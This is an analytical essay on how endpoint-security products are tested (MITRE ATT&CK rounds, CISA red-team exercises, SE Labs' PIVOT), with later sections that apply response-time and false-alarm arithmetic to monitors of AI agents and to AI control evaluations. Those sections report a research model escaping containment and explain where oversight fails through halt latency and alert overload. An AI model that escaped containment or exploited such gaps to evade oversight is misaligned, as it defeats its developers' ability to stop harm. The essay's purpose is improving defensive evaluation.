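In test 2, the attacker logged in with stolen details, which could have looked like an employee working remotely, then downloaded a program, ran it and connected to an outside server. Only half of the products blocked the attack at that stage. Most of the others blocked it later, while the program was gathering information about the computer. That was late by Shen and colleagues' standard, but it was before the last step, stealing more login details. Missing data may have caused part of the delay, since only about 64% of products had recorded the third step in the detection test.

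Shen and colleagues found such delays in all the scenarios they examined. They attribute the delays to some products waiting for suspicious actions to accumulate before blocking a program. Waiting lowers the risk of blocking harmless work, but it gives the attacker more time. Some of these products never blocked the attack.

### Whether products need to see the whole chain

For protection tests 3 to 6, MITRE took one continuous attack on a single computer from the detection test and split it into four separate attacks. Shen and colleagues noted that block rates were much lower in tests 3, 4 and 5, and concluded that blocking a step is hard to justify without information about what led up to it. Test 4 had only two steps, in which the attacker copied the contents of the disk and of the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, much as an administrator might when making a backup.

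Their explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The steps in test 6 were isolated too, and 20 of 22 products blocked them. Tests 3, 4 and 5 also used stealthier actions than the others, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so stealth may have caused some or all of the drop. To separate the two causes, MITRE would have to run the same steps alone and as part of a chain, with blocking switched on each time.

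When an attack runs as one chain and the product blocks the first step, the later steps go untested. Splitting the chain into separate tests has the advantage of showing whether the product could still stop an attacker who got in some other way.

MITRE used short attacks again in 2024, calling them "micro emulations" and describing them as brief sequences of techniques that real attackers often use together once inside a network (MITRE, 2024). ESET, whose product faced ten of these tests, objected that they mostly consisted of isolated steps, some not clearly malicious. Blocking such steps on a customer's network could interrupt legitimate work. ESET argued that real attackers build up to their goal and that a product should use that build-up to decide when to act.

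ESET's objection is sound where a step could be either an attack or legitimate work, even though ESET had a reason to criticise tests in which, by its own account, it had room for improvement. A product that blocks every copy of the registry would pass such a test, but it would also interfere with administrators' backups. MITRE ran into the same difficulty in 2025, when it dropped a test of attackers tampering with the systems that verify users' identities because, according to Forrester, legitimate administration was too hard to tell apart from the attack.

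### Stopping an attack before the damage

The 2025 round had seven protection tests, including the one that MITRE dropped and one made up entirely of harmless actions. Forrester reports that MITRE aimed to measure both whether blocking happened and what effect it had. MITRE wanted to know whether the product stopped the attacker before they could steal login details or gain lasting access.

Those two events matter because blocking a program does not reverse them. If an attacker has copied an administrator's password, they can log in again from another computer after the product has removed the malware. The company has to find out which passwords the attacker took and change them. A product that blocks the attack one step earlier saves the company that work and may prevent a second break-in.

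SE Labs' PIVOT test, with its first results due in January 2027, will follow each attack from beginning to end. According to Poireault, SE Labs says that buyers will be able to distinguish between products that:

- identified malicious activity
- interrupted the attack before significant harm was possible
- detected activity but still let the attacker gain more privileges or move further through the network.

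A buyer learns more from these outcomes than from a block rate. However, the first overlaps with the third unless SE Labs reports what happened after the product identified the activity. SE Labs will also have to define "significant harm". For a hospital, ten minutes without access to patient records may be significant, whereas a law firm may care more about a single stolen file.

### How response time changes the result

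Two organisations with the same detection coverage can suffer very different losses. In a simple example, an attack has five steps, ten minutes apart, and the harm occurs at the fifth. The product detects each step with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, so on average it detects half of the steps. A detection leads to a response that ends the attack.

If the response is instant, a detection at any of the first four steps prevents the harm. The chance of missing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%, so the organisation prevents the harm in 93.75% of attacks. If the response takes 25 minutes, only the first two steps come early enough. The third happens 20 minutes before the harm, which is too late. The general formula is:

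**Probability of preventing the harm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

Here *p* is the probability of detecting a step, and *k* is the number of steps that happen early enough for the response to finish before the harm.

| Response time | Steps that come early enough (*k*) | Attacks in which the harm is prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 4 | 93.75% |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 87.5% |
| 25 minutes | 2 | 75% |
| 35 minutes | 1 | 50% |
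| 60 minutes | 0 | 0% |

A MITRE detection test would give the same average coverage in every row. An organisation with a 25-minute response could raise its chance of stopping the attack to 93.75% either by responding instantly or by increasing its detection probability from 50% to 75%. With a 60-minute response, better detection would not help, because even an alarm at the first step would come too late.

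Which steps a product detects also matters. With a 25-minute response, a product that always catches the first two steps and misses the rest prevents the harm every time, although its coverage is only 40%. One that misses the first two and always catches the last three has 60% coverage but never prevents the harm. This supports ESET's argument that a product needs to catch only enough of the important steps to trigger a response, provided that it catches them early.

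Detections are unlikely to be independent, whether in a real attack or in a MITRE scenario. In the extreme case, the product detects all five steps in half of attacks and none in the other half. Average coverage is still 50%, but even an instant response now prevents the harm in only 50% of attacks. A 25-minute response prevents it just as often, because whenever the product detects anything, it detects the first step.

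For cases in between, let the product behave in this all-or-nothing way in a share *c* of attacks and detect steps independently in the rest. The correlation between any two steps is then equal to *c*. As long as at least one step comes early enough, the formula becomes:

**Probability of preventing the harm = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)**

With a correlation of 0.5, an instant response prevents the harm in about 72% of attacks and a 25-minute response prevents it in 62.5%. Correlation makes both organisations less safe and narrows the gap between them. Testers who report only average coverage also hide this effect.

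Every response in the example works, which favors the defenders. In practice, staff may dismiss the alarm, or they may isolate one computer while the attacker continues from another.

### CISA's test of two organisations

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests whole organisations, including the people who have to act on alarms. In August 2026 it published the results of two red-team exercises it had run at the same time, with similar methods, on a government services organisation and a water utility. The fullest press account, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), reports that the two organisations responded very differently.

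At the government organisation, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords. It used the application to send deceptive emails from an internal address, and gained access to four workstations. From there it took control of the domain, the system that manages the organisation's users and computers. It also reached three sensitive business systems and read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. Nobody had, and the organisation learned of the break-in only when CISA told it afterwards (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*).

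The organisation's security software had raised alarms, but thousands of false positives obscured them, and its security teams could not see one another's information. Analysts had no procedure for passing an alarm on and little authority to act. One genuine alarm would have counted as a success in a MITRE detection test, but analysts dismissed it as false because they could not find out who was responsible for the server it concerned.

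Staff at the water utility detected the first malicious programs as each one ran. They isolated the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes, which cut the red team's connection before the team could spread.

CISA continued the exercise with a trusted insider at the utility, who ran the red team's program on a chosen computer to give the team the access it would otherwise have had. The team then found weaknesses like those at the government organisation, including passwords stored in readable form, and took control of the utility's domain as well. It reached a computer on the edge of the network that runs the water equipment. The team could not control that computer remotely because it blocked outgoing internet connections, and the team did not enter the equipment network.

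A test that recorded only the final outcome would have given both organisations the same failing grade. CISA's report is more useful because it separates the attack that the utility stopped from the one that began with CISA's help. It shows both that the utility's staff responded well to the emails and how much damage an intruder could do if the staff missed one.

CISA attributed the different responses to people and processes. Two organisations are too few to confirm this, because their networks and software also differed. But the dismissed alarm shows that a detection can fail to produce a response, which a test of the product alone could not have revealed.

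### Reviewing an AI agent's actions or holding them for approval

The same response-time calculation applies to AI agents and hackers, but agents may leave much less time to respond. If an agent takes the five steps ten seconds apart instead of ten minutes apart, the harm occurs 40 seconds after the first step. A person who took two minutes to respond, the fastest time at the water utility, would be too late even if alerted at the first step.

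AI companies are building faster ways to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reported that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. If the system fails, the output also stops. This design is sensible because a fault in the safeguard interrupts work instead of leaving a model unsupervised.

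In the example with steps ten seconds apart, a halt that takes 35 seconds prevents the harm only if the monitor catches the attack at the first step, even when the alarm and the order to halt are immediate. The company would prevent the harm in half of the attacks, or in none if the steps were five seconds apart.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from an environment meant to keep it offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

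OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false positive and halts the process if they cannot, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The limit prevents staff from leaving an alert unresolved indefinitely, which happened with alarms at the government organisation. But if the alert took 15 minutes, the decision another 30 and the halt 35 seconds more, the whole response would take almost 46 minutes. That would be too late to prevent any harm even in the slower example, where steps are ten minutes apart.

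A control evaluation should therefore measure the time from the first harmful action to the halt, and report each part separately. The people who normally handle alerts should take part without knowing when the test will happen, since they would otherwise watch more closely than usual. Testers should also check what continues after the halt, because stopping a model's output does not recall a file that has already left the company, and a program the model started may still be running.

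The alternative is to hold each action until a person or another AI model approves it. The agent has to wait, so the length of the review no longer affects safety. In the five-step example, the reviewer can also catch the fifth step before it happens, which raises the probability of preventing the harm to 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Making employees wait for approval of every command would be impractical, but companies can build this pause into an agent's tools.

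Reviews delay the agent's work. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each review lasts five minutes, it will spend almost 17 hours waiting. Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless actions may also stop reading them carefully, which would make them less likely to catch a harmful one.

Approval is therefore best kept for actions whose harm is irreversible, such as publishing a secret or deleting a database that has no backup. When an agent changes a program's code, the company can usually restore the old version, so a review the next day may be enough, but only if somebody notices the change before others rely on it. A company can also restore an altered research result from its records, but it may already have made decisions based on the wrong one.

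Reviewers who approve actions one at a time face the problem that ESET raised about isolated protection tests. An action that looks harmless alone may look alarming after the actions that preceded it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a long-running model used internally, which failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and restored limited use only after it added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. Reviewers should also see the actions that led up to the one they are approving.

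Testers can adapt MITRE's two kinds of test to find out whether such safeguards work. In a sealed environment with simulated harm, they can let the attack run to its end and record everything the monitors detect. They can then repeat it with all the safeguards active, and note whether the harm occurred and whether the developer could have reversed it. When the safeguards stop an attack early, the testers should restart it from a later point, as CISA did at the water utility, and report that result separately. Otherwise, one strong early safeguard could hide weaknesses in all the others.

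## Counting false alarms, 2024 to 2025

In a test that contains only attacks, a product that flags every action scores the same as a perfect one. Anti-virus laboratories guard against this by including clean files, but MITRE's Enterprise rounds had no such check for years. When MITRE Engenuity invited vendors to the 2024 round, it listed background noise and false-positive rates as new features. WithSecure, a participant, described the earlier tests as "zero-noise lab environments".

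### Harmless actions in the 2024 round

In 2024, MITRE's staff carried out harmless actions while the attack was under way. MITRE's examples of such actions were employees sharing files and routine system maintenance. According to the rules reproduced by Palo Alto Networks, MITRE recorded a false positive if a product blocked a harmless action or raised an alarm about it, but not if the product only logged it. Some of the harmless actions used techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. Forrester reported that MITRE generated some of them with AppleScript, a Mac automation tool that attackers also use.

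Palo Alto Networks counted 20 harmless actions in the detection tests, alongside 80 attack sub-steps. For the protection tests, the company reported 30 harmless actions in a December 2024 blog post but 28 in its later guide.

In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, William Booth, the general manager of the evaluations, said that some vendors had 100% detection but a false-positive rate of 90%. Some had a higher false-positive rate than detection rate. An alarm from a product with rates of 100% and 90% is weak evidence of an attack, because the product is only 1.11 times as likely to flag an attacker's action as a harmless one. A vendor could score 90% on both measures by flagging nine actions in ten at random.

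Such a product might flag less than 90% of all office activity. *The Numbers Game* (Zugec, 2024), an analysis for the vendor Bitdefender, calls MITRE's harmless actions "booby traps" and notes that they reveal only some of a product's false positives. Bitdefender's product had six false positives, all on Windows, and analytic coverage of 91% of all sub-steps. If there were 20 harmless actions, its false-positive rate on them was 30%.

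Twenty actions are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A product that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of flagging none of the 20. On a network with 100,000 harmless events a day, the same product would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. MITRE's measure can therefore expose a product set to flag actions indiscriminately, but a perfect result is weak evidence that staff could handle the product's false alarms in daily use.

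MITRE may also have encouraged more alarms in 2024 by removing the telemetry category, which had given products credit for recording an action without raising an alarm. WithSecure welcomed the change because vendors had been presenting tens of thousands of logged events as evidence of detection. But for an ambiguous action such as running ipconfig, a log entry may be the best response, as MITRE had explained in a 2018 paper. Under the new rules, a product that only logged the attacker's use of ipconfig would get "none". Removing telemetry therefore rewards vendors for turning log entries into alarms, even though counting false positives discourages unnecessary ones.

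### How many alarms the products raised

MITRE also began to publish the number of alarms each product raised, by severity. Alarm volume differs from the number of false positives, because a product can raise 300 alarms about one attack and be right every time. Staff still have to work out that all 300 concern the same intruder.

The number of alarms varied enormously between products. Forrester found that one vendor had raised more than a million alarms in three attack scenarios. Even counting only alarms of high or critical severity, the totals ranged from fewer than ten to more than 5,000. A few products raised fewer than ten alarms per attack and still showed the whole attack, which Forrester considered ideal. Most raised a separate alarm for each suspicious event they detected.

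Averages are misleading here. ThreatDown, which raised 504 alarms, put the average for the 19 vendors at over 60,520, or about 1.15 million alarms in total. The vendor with more than a million probably accounted for most of them. Zugec gives a lower average of 35,000 for Bitdefender's competitors, and a median of only 209. ThreatDown's 504 alarms were more than twice that median, which is a much better guide to a typical product than the average.

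Forrester also estimated what the alarms would cost a company that copies them into a central system for analysis. It assumed one kilobyte per alarm, $0.30 per gigabyte to bring in and store the data, and a LockBit ransomware attack on 10,000 machines. The alarms from that attack would cost between $0.006 and $471.192, depending on the product.

Those figures imply between two and about 157,000 alarms per machine. Even the higher storage bill is small for a company with 10,000 machines, but staff time costs much more. At one minute per alarm, an analyst would need more than 2,600 hours, or over a year of full-time work, to review 157,000 alarms from a single machine. In practice nobody would read them all, and the main problem would be the alarms that staff missed.

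Some vendors still turned up their products' sensitivity despite the new measures. Techzine reported that some turned all kinds of noise into alarms, using settings that would overwhelm a real security team. MITRE published false positives and alarm volumes beside the detection results but did not lower a vendor's detection figure because of them, so a vendor could still advertise 100% detection without mentioning either.

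Low alarm volume also became a selling point. SentinelOne (2024) put "88% Less Noise" in the headline of its announcement. Cynet complained in *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that vendors were inventing measures such as "Best Signal-to-Noise Ratio", which MITRE did not endorse. Such a ratio is easy to abuse because a product that raises one correct alarm and misses everything else gets a perfect score.

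### The harmless-only test of 2025

Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked at least one action in the 2025 protection test that contained only harmless actions. Blocking a harmless action is a more serious mistake than raising a false alarm about it, because a block can interrupt a customer's work before anyone has looked at the case.

The vendors' announcements were less informative. Cybereason advertised 100% accuracy and "minimal noise from benign activity". It may have meant only the detection tests, but a buyer would not have guessed that its product had blocked harmless work. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed zero false positives, which is consistent with Forrester's account.

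A separate test for false alarms has an advantage over MITRE's 2024 approach of mixing harmless activity with attacks. Once a product has detected an intruder on a computer, it may reasonably treat everything else there as suspicious, including an administrator's ordinary commands. That justification for blocking something doesn't apply when no attack is under way. But a separate test leaves out a situation that matters to customers, in which administrators have to work on a computer that an intruder has reached. Testers need both kinds of test and should report the results separately.

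In the detection tests that year, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alarms per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. The first three vendors' products combined related alarms into a single case, so Forrester did not think they had necessarily detected less. Many of the alarms from Sophos and Trend Micro were of low or medium severity, and the products may hide some of those from users.

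Fewer alarms do not always mean less work, because one case may contain 50 events that someone has to read. A product that groups too many events together could also hide a second intruder in a case about the first. Measuring how long analysts take to reach a correct conclusion would be a fairer comparison than counting alarms.

### The dropped identity test

The protection test that MITRE dropped involved tampering with an identity provider, the system that checks who is logging in. MITRE dropped it because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. Companies can set up trust between two identity providers so that one accepts logins approved by the other. An administrator might do this after a merger, but an attacker with enough privileges can also do it with a provider they control and then log in as an employee.

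The testers knew which actions were part of the attack, but a product can use only the records those actions leave. If an administrator and an attacker leave identical records, any product has to treat them alike, so it will either miss the attack or raise a false positive, even if it is well made.

*Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. It recommends checking the context, including who acted, what they did, when and where, and what happened before and after. For example, a user may have an innocent reason to look up information about one computer or the shared folders on another, but several such actions involving the same user or machine start to look like an attack.

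In one case from the same round, context was enough to make commands suspicious. Sophos noticed that the imitated Scattered Spider attacker ran several commands that a legitimate administrator also ran elsewhere in the scenario, so an analyst could not have told the two apart from those commands alone. Sophos thought the attacker's commands deserved investigation because the user had logged in remotely from an outside address and some of the commands were rare on that computer.

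MITRE could perhaps have saved the identity test by adding context, such as a list of changes that the imaginary company had approved. Only the administrator's change would be on the list, so a product with access to it could classify both changes correctly. MITRE could also have accepted a request for human review as the correct response to either change. Many companies would want such a review anyway for an action that lets outsiders log in.

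Dropping the test was fair to the vendors, but it left buyers with no information about an attack that is dangerous because it looks like routine administration. If testers remove every case that is hard to label, the remaining cases will be easier than real work, and both detection and false-positive rates will look better than they should. A good alternative is to leave the ambiguous cases out of the main score and publish how each product handled them.

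### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

McHugh's example of a million decisions showed that even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. People tend to overlook this because they focus on the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson worked out the consequences for a small computer network. He assumed 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer who had other duties.

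At the 0.1% false-positive rate that McHugh used, again only about 2% of the alarms are real, even if the system catches both intrusions. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to one in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At that false-positive rate, lowering detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He concluded that intrusion detection systems were limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, not their ability to recognise intrusions.

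The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that watches AI agents. Suppose that a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and that the monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is:

**Real share = (*h* × *d*) ÷ (*h* × *d* + *b* × *f*)**

Here *h* and *b* are the numbers of harmful and harmless actions, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. On average, the monitor raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones a day, so only 0.94% of alarms are real. Perfect detection would raise that share to just 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to less than 0.01%.

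A control evaluation can easily hide the problem. If testers run the monitor on 50 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones, it will raise an average of 47.5 true alarms and 0.5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms will be real. Only the mixture of actions has changed, not the monitor. Testers should therefore measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, then calculate the share of real alarms for several plausible numbers of harmful actions, since nobody knows how often an agent would attempt harm. They should not report the share from an artificial mixture.

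### Comparing AI monitors at the same workload

Which of two monitors is better can depend on how many alarms the staff can review. Suppose that monitor A is the one just described, and that monitor B catches only 70% of harmful actions but wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. A raises about 1,009 alarms a day and B about 107. If staff pick alarms to review at random and always judge them correctly, they will find this many harmful actions on average:

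| Alarms reviewed per day | Harmful actions found with A | Harmful actions found with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 1,010 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

A is better only if staff can review more than about 740 alarms a day. At five minutes each, that is over 60 hours, or a full day's work for about eight people. A company with two reviewers should choose B, although A has the higher detection rate.

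The comparison is somewhat unfair to A, because many monitors give each action a suspicion score. Staff could then start with the most suspicious actions instead of choosing at random, and A might do as well as B or better. The fair method is to set the workload first. Lincoln Laboratory did something similar in 1998 when it compared detection rates at ten false positives a day. For AI monitors, the testers could proceed as follows:

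1. The developer states how many alarms its staff can review each day and shows that it employs enough people to do so.
2. The testers run each monitor on a sample of harmless work and set the score that triggers an alarm so that the expected number fits that limit.
3. They keep this setting and run the attacks.
4. They count the attacks that reviewers recognise in time to prevent the harm.

If alarms stop an agent automatically, the limit on false alarms should be the number of interruptions engineers will accept. If there are more than that, they will have good reason to switch the monitor off.

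AI developers may be able to review far more alarms than a security team can, because another AI model can do the first review. Suppose that a second model passes on 90% of A's true alarms and 5% of its false ones. Staff would then receive about 59 alarms a day, and roughly one in seven would be real. This is a large improvement, but the calculation assumes that harmless actions wrongly flagged by the first model are no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged by the second. Two similar models may well make the same mistakes, so testers should measure the error rates of the two models together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

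The sample of harmless work has to be large and realistic. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless actions, testers need about 3,000 independent harmless actions with no false positives, not 20. A developer whose agents take thousands of actions a day should be able to collect that many, though actions from the same task are not independent. The sample should include busy periods, such as the days before a product launch, when there may be more alarms than staff can review. Testers should also add harmless actions that look suspicious, as MITRE did, but report those results separately, because the false-positive rate on deliberately confusing cases does not predict the daily number of alarms.

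Labelling will be at least as difficult as it was in MITRE's identity test. AI testers can usually read the instructions an agent received, which helps. If an engineer asked the agent to delete a database, the deletion is probably legitimate. But an instruction to "clean up old files" may not make clear which files the engineer meant.

Some actions are unwanted without being hostile. Most of the events that Google DeepMind's prototype monitor flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, and a test that labels actions by motive would count those alarms as false positives. That would be a mistake if the agent was about to destroy someone's work. Testers should instead ask whether the company would have wanted somebody to check the action before it took effect. Two people should answer independently before seeing the monitor's verdicts, and the testers should publish how many cases the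 two disagreed on.

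## Voluntary tests and the departure of large vendors, 2025 to 2026

Vendors pay to enter MITRE's evaluations and can opt out in any year. About 30 took part in the Enterprise round of 2023, but only 11 in 2025. Three of the largest, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, announced in 2025 that they would skip that year's round. Their absence left buyers without results for widely used products and made the remaining results harder to interpret.

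### The fall from 30 vendors to 11

Participation was roughly level in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 19 vendors in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Sources differ slightly on when it peaked. Techzine counts 30 vendors in 2022 and 29 in 2023, while Poireault gives 30 for 2023.

The larger drop therefore came a year before the well-known withdrawals. CrowdStrike did not take part in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Reddit user who claimed to work at CrowdStrike and suggested that the test was due to start shortly after the global outage that affected the company's product that July. CrowdStrike returned in 2025, so at least nine vendors must have left that year, and the three large companies account for no more than a third of them. The managed-services tests also shrank, from the 16 participants that MITRE named in 2022 to 11 in 2024.

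### Why the large vendors left

Microsoft withdrew first, on 13 June 2025. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the company wanted to concentrate on new products and on its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve its own security. Microsoft had used MITRE's results to promote its product as recently as December 2024. The other two companies gave similar reasons on 12 September. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives", and Palo Alto Networks wanted to speed up work on its platform. Palo Alto Networks added that it still took part in other outside tests, including those of SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

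All three companies praised MITRE, and none criticised the test. They said what they would rather have their engineers do, but not why they no longer considered the evaluation worth the time.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that he was in close contact with all three and thought he knew their reasons. He agreed that taking part demanded a lot of staff time, and conceded that MITRE, which tries to make each test harder than the last, might have gone too far in 2025. MITRE's annual forum, where vendors helped set the test's objectives, had also lapsed over the previous couple of years. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, pointed to two difficulties: MITRE had started counting alarms in 2024, and it was adding cloud services in 2025.

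Critics thought the evaluations had become publicity. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called them "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily to win good press instead of improving security. He also suspected that budget pressure on MITRE had given some vendors a chance to withdraw. CrowdStrike itself took part that year and advertised a perfect result. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the evaluations a distraction from building better products.

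Chelmo (2026) wrote in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* that, for a marketing director, a good result is excellent advertising and a poor one takes months of damage control. Vendors' engineers also spend months preparing. Chelmo, whose company Exabeam sells software that works with many EDR products, said that the belief that some vendors cheat discourages vendors that lack the resources to prepare as much. He alleged, without giving evidence, that many vendors had added a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool to their products' threat data for the 2023 round.

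These explanations are compatible. If vendors spend months preparing mainly for the publicity, they gain less once several competitors can also advertise 100%. Palo Alto Networks said it had detected everything at the most detailed level in its last two rounds. A third perfect score would have added little, and anything lower would have looked like a decline. This may explain why companies with excellent results left along with companies with poor ones, although none of the three vendors gave this as a reason.

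Staying out of the evaluations can also lose a vendor major deals, according to ESET, because many companies use them to screen vendors. ESET took part in 2025 and benefits if buyers believe this, but Forrester requires participation for its own ranking, which supports the claim. Losing a few such deals would probably hurt a company as well known as Microsoft less than it would hurt a small vendor.

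### How departures raise the average

Techzine reports an average detection result of 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. In 2024, about two-thirds of the participants scored below 50%. The next year, weaker participants had left and the average was almost 100%.

An average can rise in this way without any improvement in the products. In this invented example, five products take the same test in two successive years, except that the two weakest drop out of the second:

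| Product | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% |
| B | 90% | 90% |
| C | 70% | 70% |
| D | 50% | Absent |
| E | 45% | Absent |
| Average of participants | 70% | 85% |

The average rises by 15 percentage points even though every product is only as good as before. This is called a selection effect. Comparing only the products tested in both years removes it here, since A, B and C average 85% each time. With MITRE's results, that comparison would still mix changes in the products with changes in the attack.

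Departures cannot explain all of the rise in scores in 2025. If two-thirds of the 19 products tested in 2024 scored below 50%, only six or seven did better. One of those was Palo Alto Networks' product, according to the company, and it did not take part in 2025. At least five of the 11 products tested in 2025 must therefore have scored below 50% in 2024 or not taken part that year. Some products may have improved. The test method also affected scores. Techzine reports that in 2024 one missed alarm could cause a second failure, because some results depended on success at an earlier stage. Sophos's perfect score in 2025 came from a rerun after a configuration change.

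Techzine took the near-perfect average as a sign that the test was outdated, while Clancy worried that the test was too hard. A hard test can still produce a near-perfect average if vendors that expect to do badly choose not to take part.

The results of the 11 are also weak evidence about the wider market. Suppose they averaged 98% and 19 other vendors would have brought the total back to 30. The average for all 30 would be about 36% if the 19 had all scored zero, and about 99% if they had all scored 100%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why the 19 stayed away.

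Buyers cannot safely assume the worst about every absent vendor, because a strong vendor may be absent to save money. That uncertainty also lets weak vendors stay out without being identified as weak. In theory, assuming the worst would solve this problem by giving every vendor with a better product than buyers assumed a reason to take part, so that only the weakest stayed out.

### MITRE's changes for 2026

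After the withdrawals, Clancy said MITRE would bring back the vendor forum for the 2026 round. Trifiletti reported that MITRE was also inviting outsiders to help shape the exercise, including its objectives and measures. She attributed changes in participation partly to how vendors balance their products and market needs. That may explain ordinary year-to-year variation, but it hardly explains a fall of almost two-thirds in two years.

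In February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme. Of its 12 members, two work for MITRE, six for companies that sell security products or services, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and two for large organisations that buy them, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. The other two come from CISA and Purdue University. The council advises on strategy, methods and quality standards. Poireault counts the evaluations as part of the programme the council supports, although MITRE's announcement does not mention them. The council cannot overrule MITRE, so the vendors' staff cannot dictate the tests, but they have three times as many seats as buyers.

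MITRE also promised to change the test itself. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised an information session on an Enterprise round with "a unified scoring framework" and "no vendor-controlled results". A single framework could make the results easier to read. The second promise may mean that vendors can no longer adjust their products for a second attempt, but the advertisement gave no details.

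MITRE is therefore trying to give vendors more say in planning the test and less influence over the results. This division is sensible because vendors know a lot about which attacks are realistic but benefit from high scores. The change may not bring the large vendors back, since a stricter test makes taking part riskier.

There is little evidence yet of whether it has. Santharam said in 2025 that ManageEngine intended to enter the 2026 Enterprise round. Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in MITRE's 2026 evaluations but did not say which series. It last took part in the 2024 managed-services round, so it may not be joining the Enterprise round. Poireault's participation figures, published in September 2026, stop at 2025, when 11 vendors took part.

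### SE Labs' PIVOT programme

Some of MITRE's former participants have joined a competing test, PIVOT, run by SE Labs. SE Labs announced the public round on 15 September 2026. Its testers had been attacking the products since July and were due to finish in October, with results to follow in January 2027. SE Labs names five participants, all of which had taken part in MITRE's evaluations: Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. CrowdStrike and Sophos had taken part as recently as 2025.

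Palo Alto Networks found the resources for a demanding new test a year after leaving MITRE's evaluation. This fits its statement that it still believed in independent testing, and suggests that it objected more to the value or terms of MITRE's evaluation than to the effort of being tested.

PIVOT's rules address several complaints about the MITRE evaluations. SE Labs publishes its method beforehand and tells vendors when the test period begins and ends, but not when the attacks will happen. It encourages vendors to submit settings like those typical customers use and forbids artificial ones. The Qihoo case showed that such a rule works only if someone checks the settings.

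Vendors also see their results before publication, which SE Labs says helps them find gaps in their products. Early disclosure lets vendors point out testing errors, too. But if a vendor could withdraw after seeing a poor result, the published results would have the same selection effect as MITRE's, but stronger, because the vendor would know its score instead of guessing it. SE Labs has said that it will publish full results for all vendors in the public round.

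Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro took part in the earlier pilot, which privately showed them how they might do. SE Labs does not list Cisco or Trend Micro for the public round. The two companies' reasons are unknown and may have nothing to do with their results. Still, letting vendors choose whether to enter the public test after a private trial makes selection possible, much as private testing did on Chatbot Arena. SE Labs could remove the doubt by asking vendors to commit to the public round before they see their pilot results.

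SE Labs does not say in its announcements who pays for PIVOT. On its website, the company lists security vendors among its clients and says its reports support their product development and "credible marketing". It also works for large organisations that buy security products.

A tester that depends on fees from vendors loses income when they leave. Even without fees, a voluntary test needs participants. MITRE is a non-profit, yet Techzine expected it to be more cautious about the complexity of its next test after so many vendors had left. The Gartner and Forrester analysts who examine SE Labs' evidence can check whether it scored an attack correctly, but they would find it harder to notice if it had chosen easier attacks to keep its clients.

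Testers can avoid some of this dependence by buying an ordinary copy of the product from a reseller, as Chelmo suggested and researchers at the University of Piraeus in Greece had done. They could then test products from vendors that refuse to take part, and vendors couldn't supply special versions for the test. But testers would lose the vendor's help with the set-up, and NSS Labs' dispute with CrowdStrike shows how serious a set-up mistake can be.

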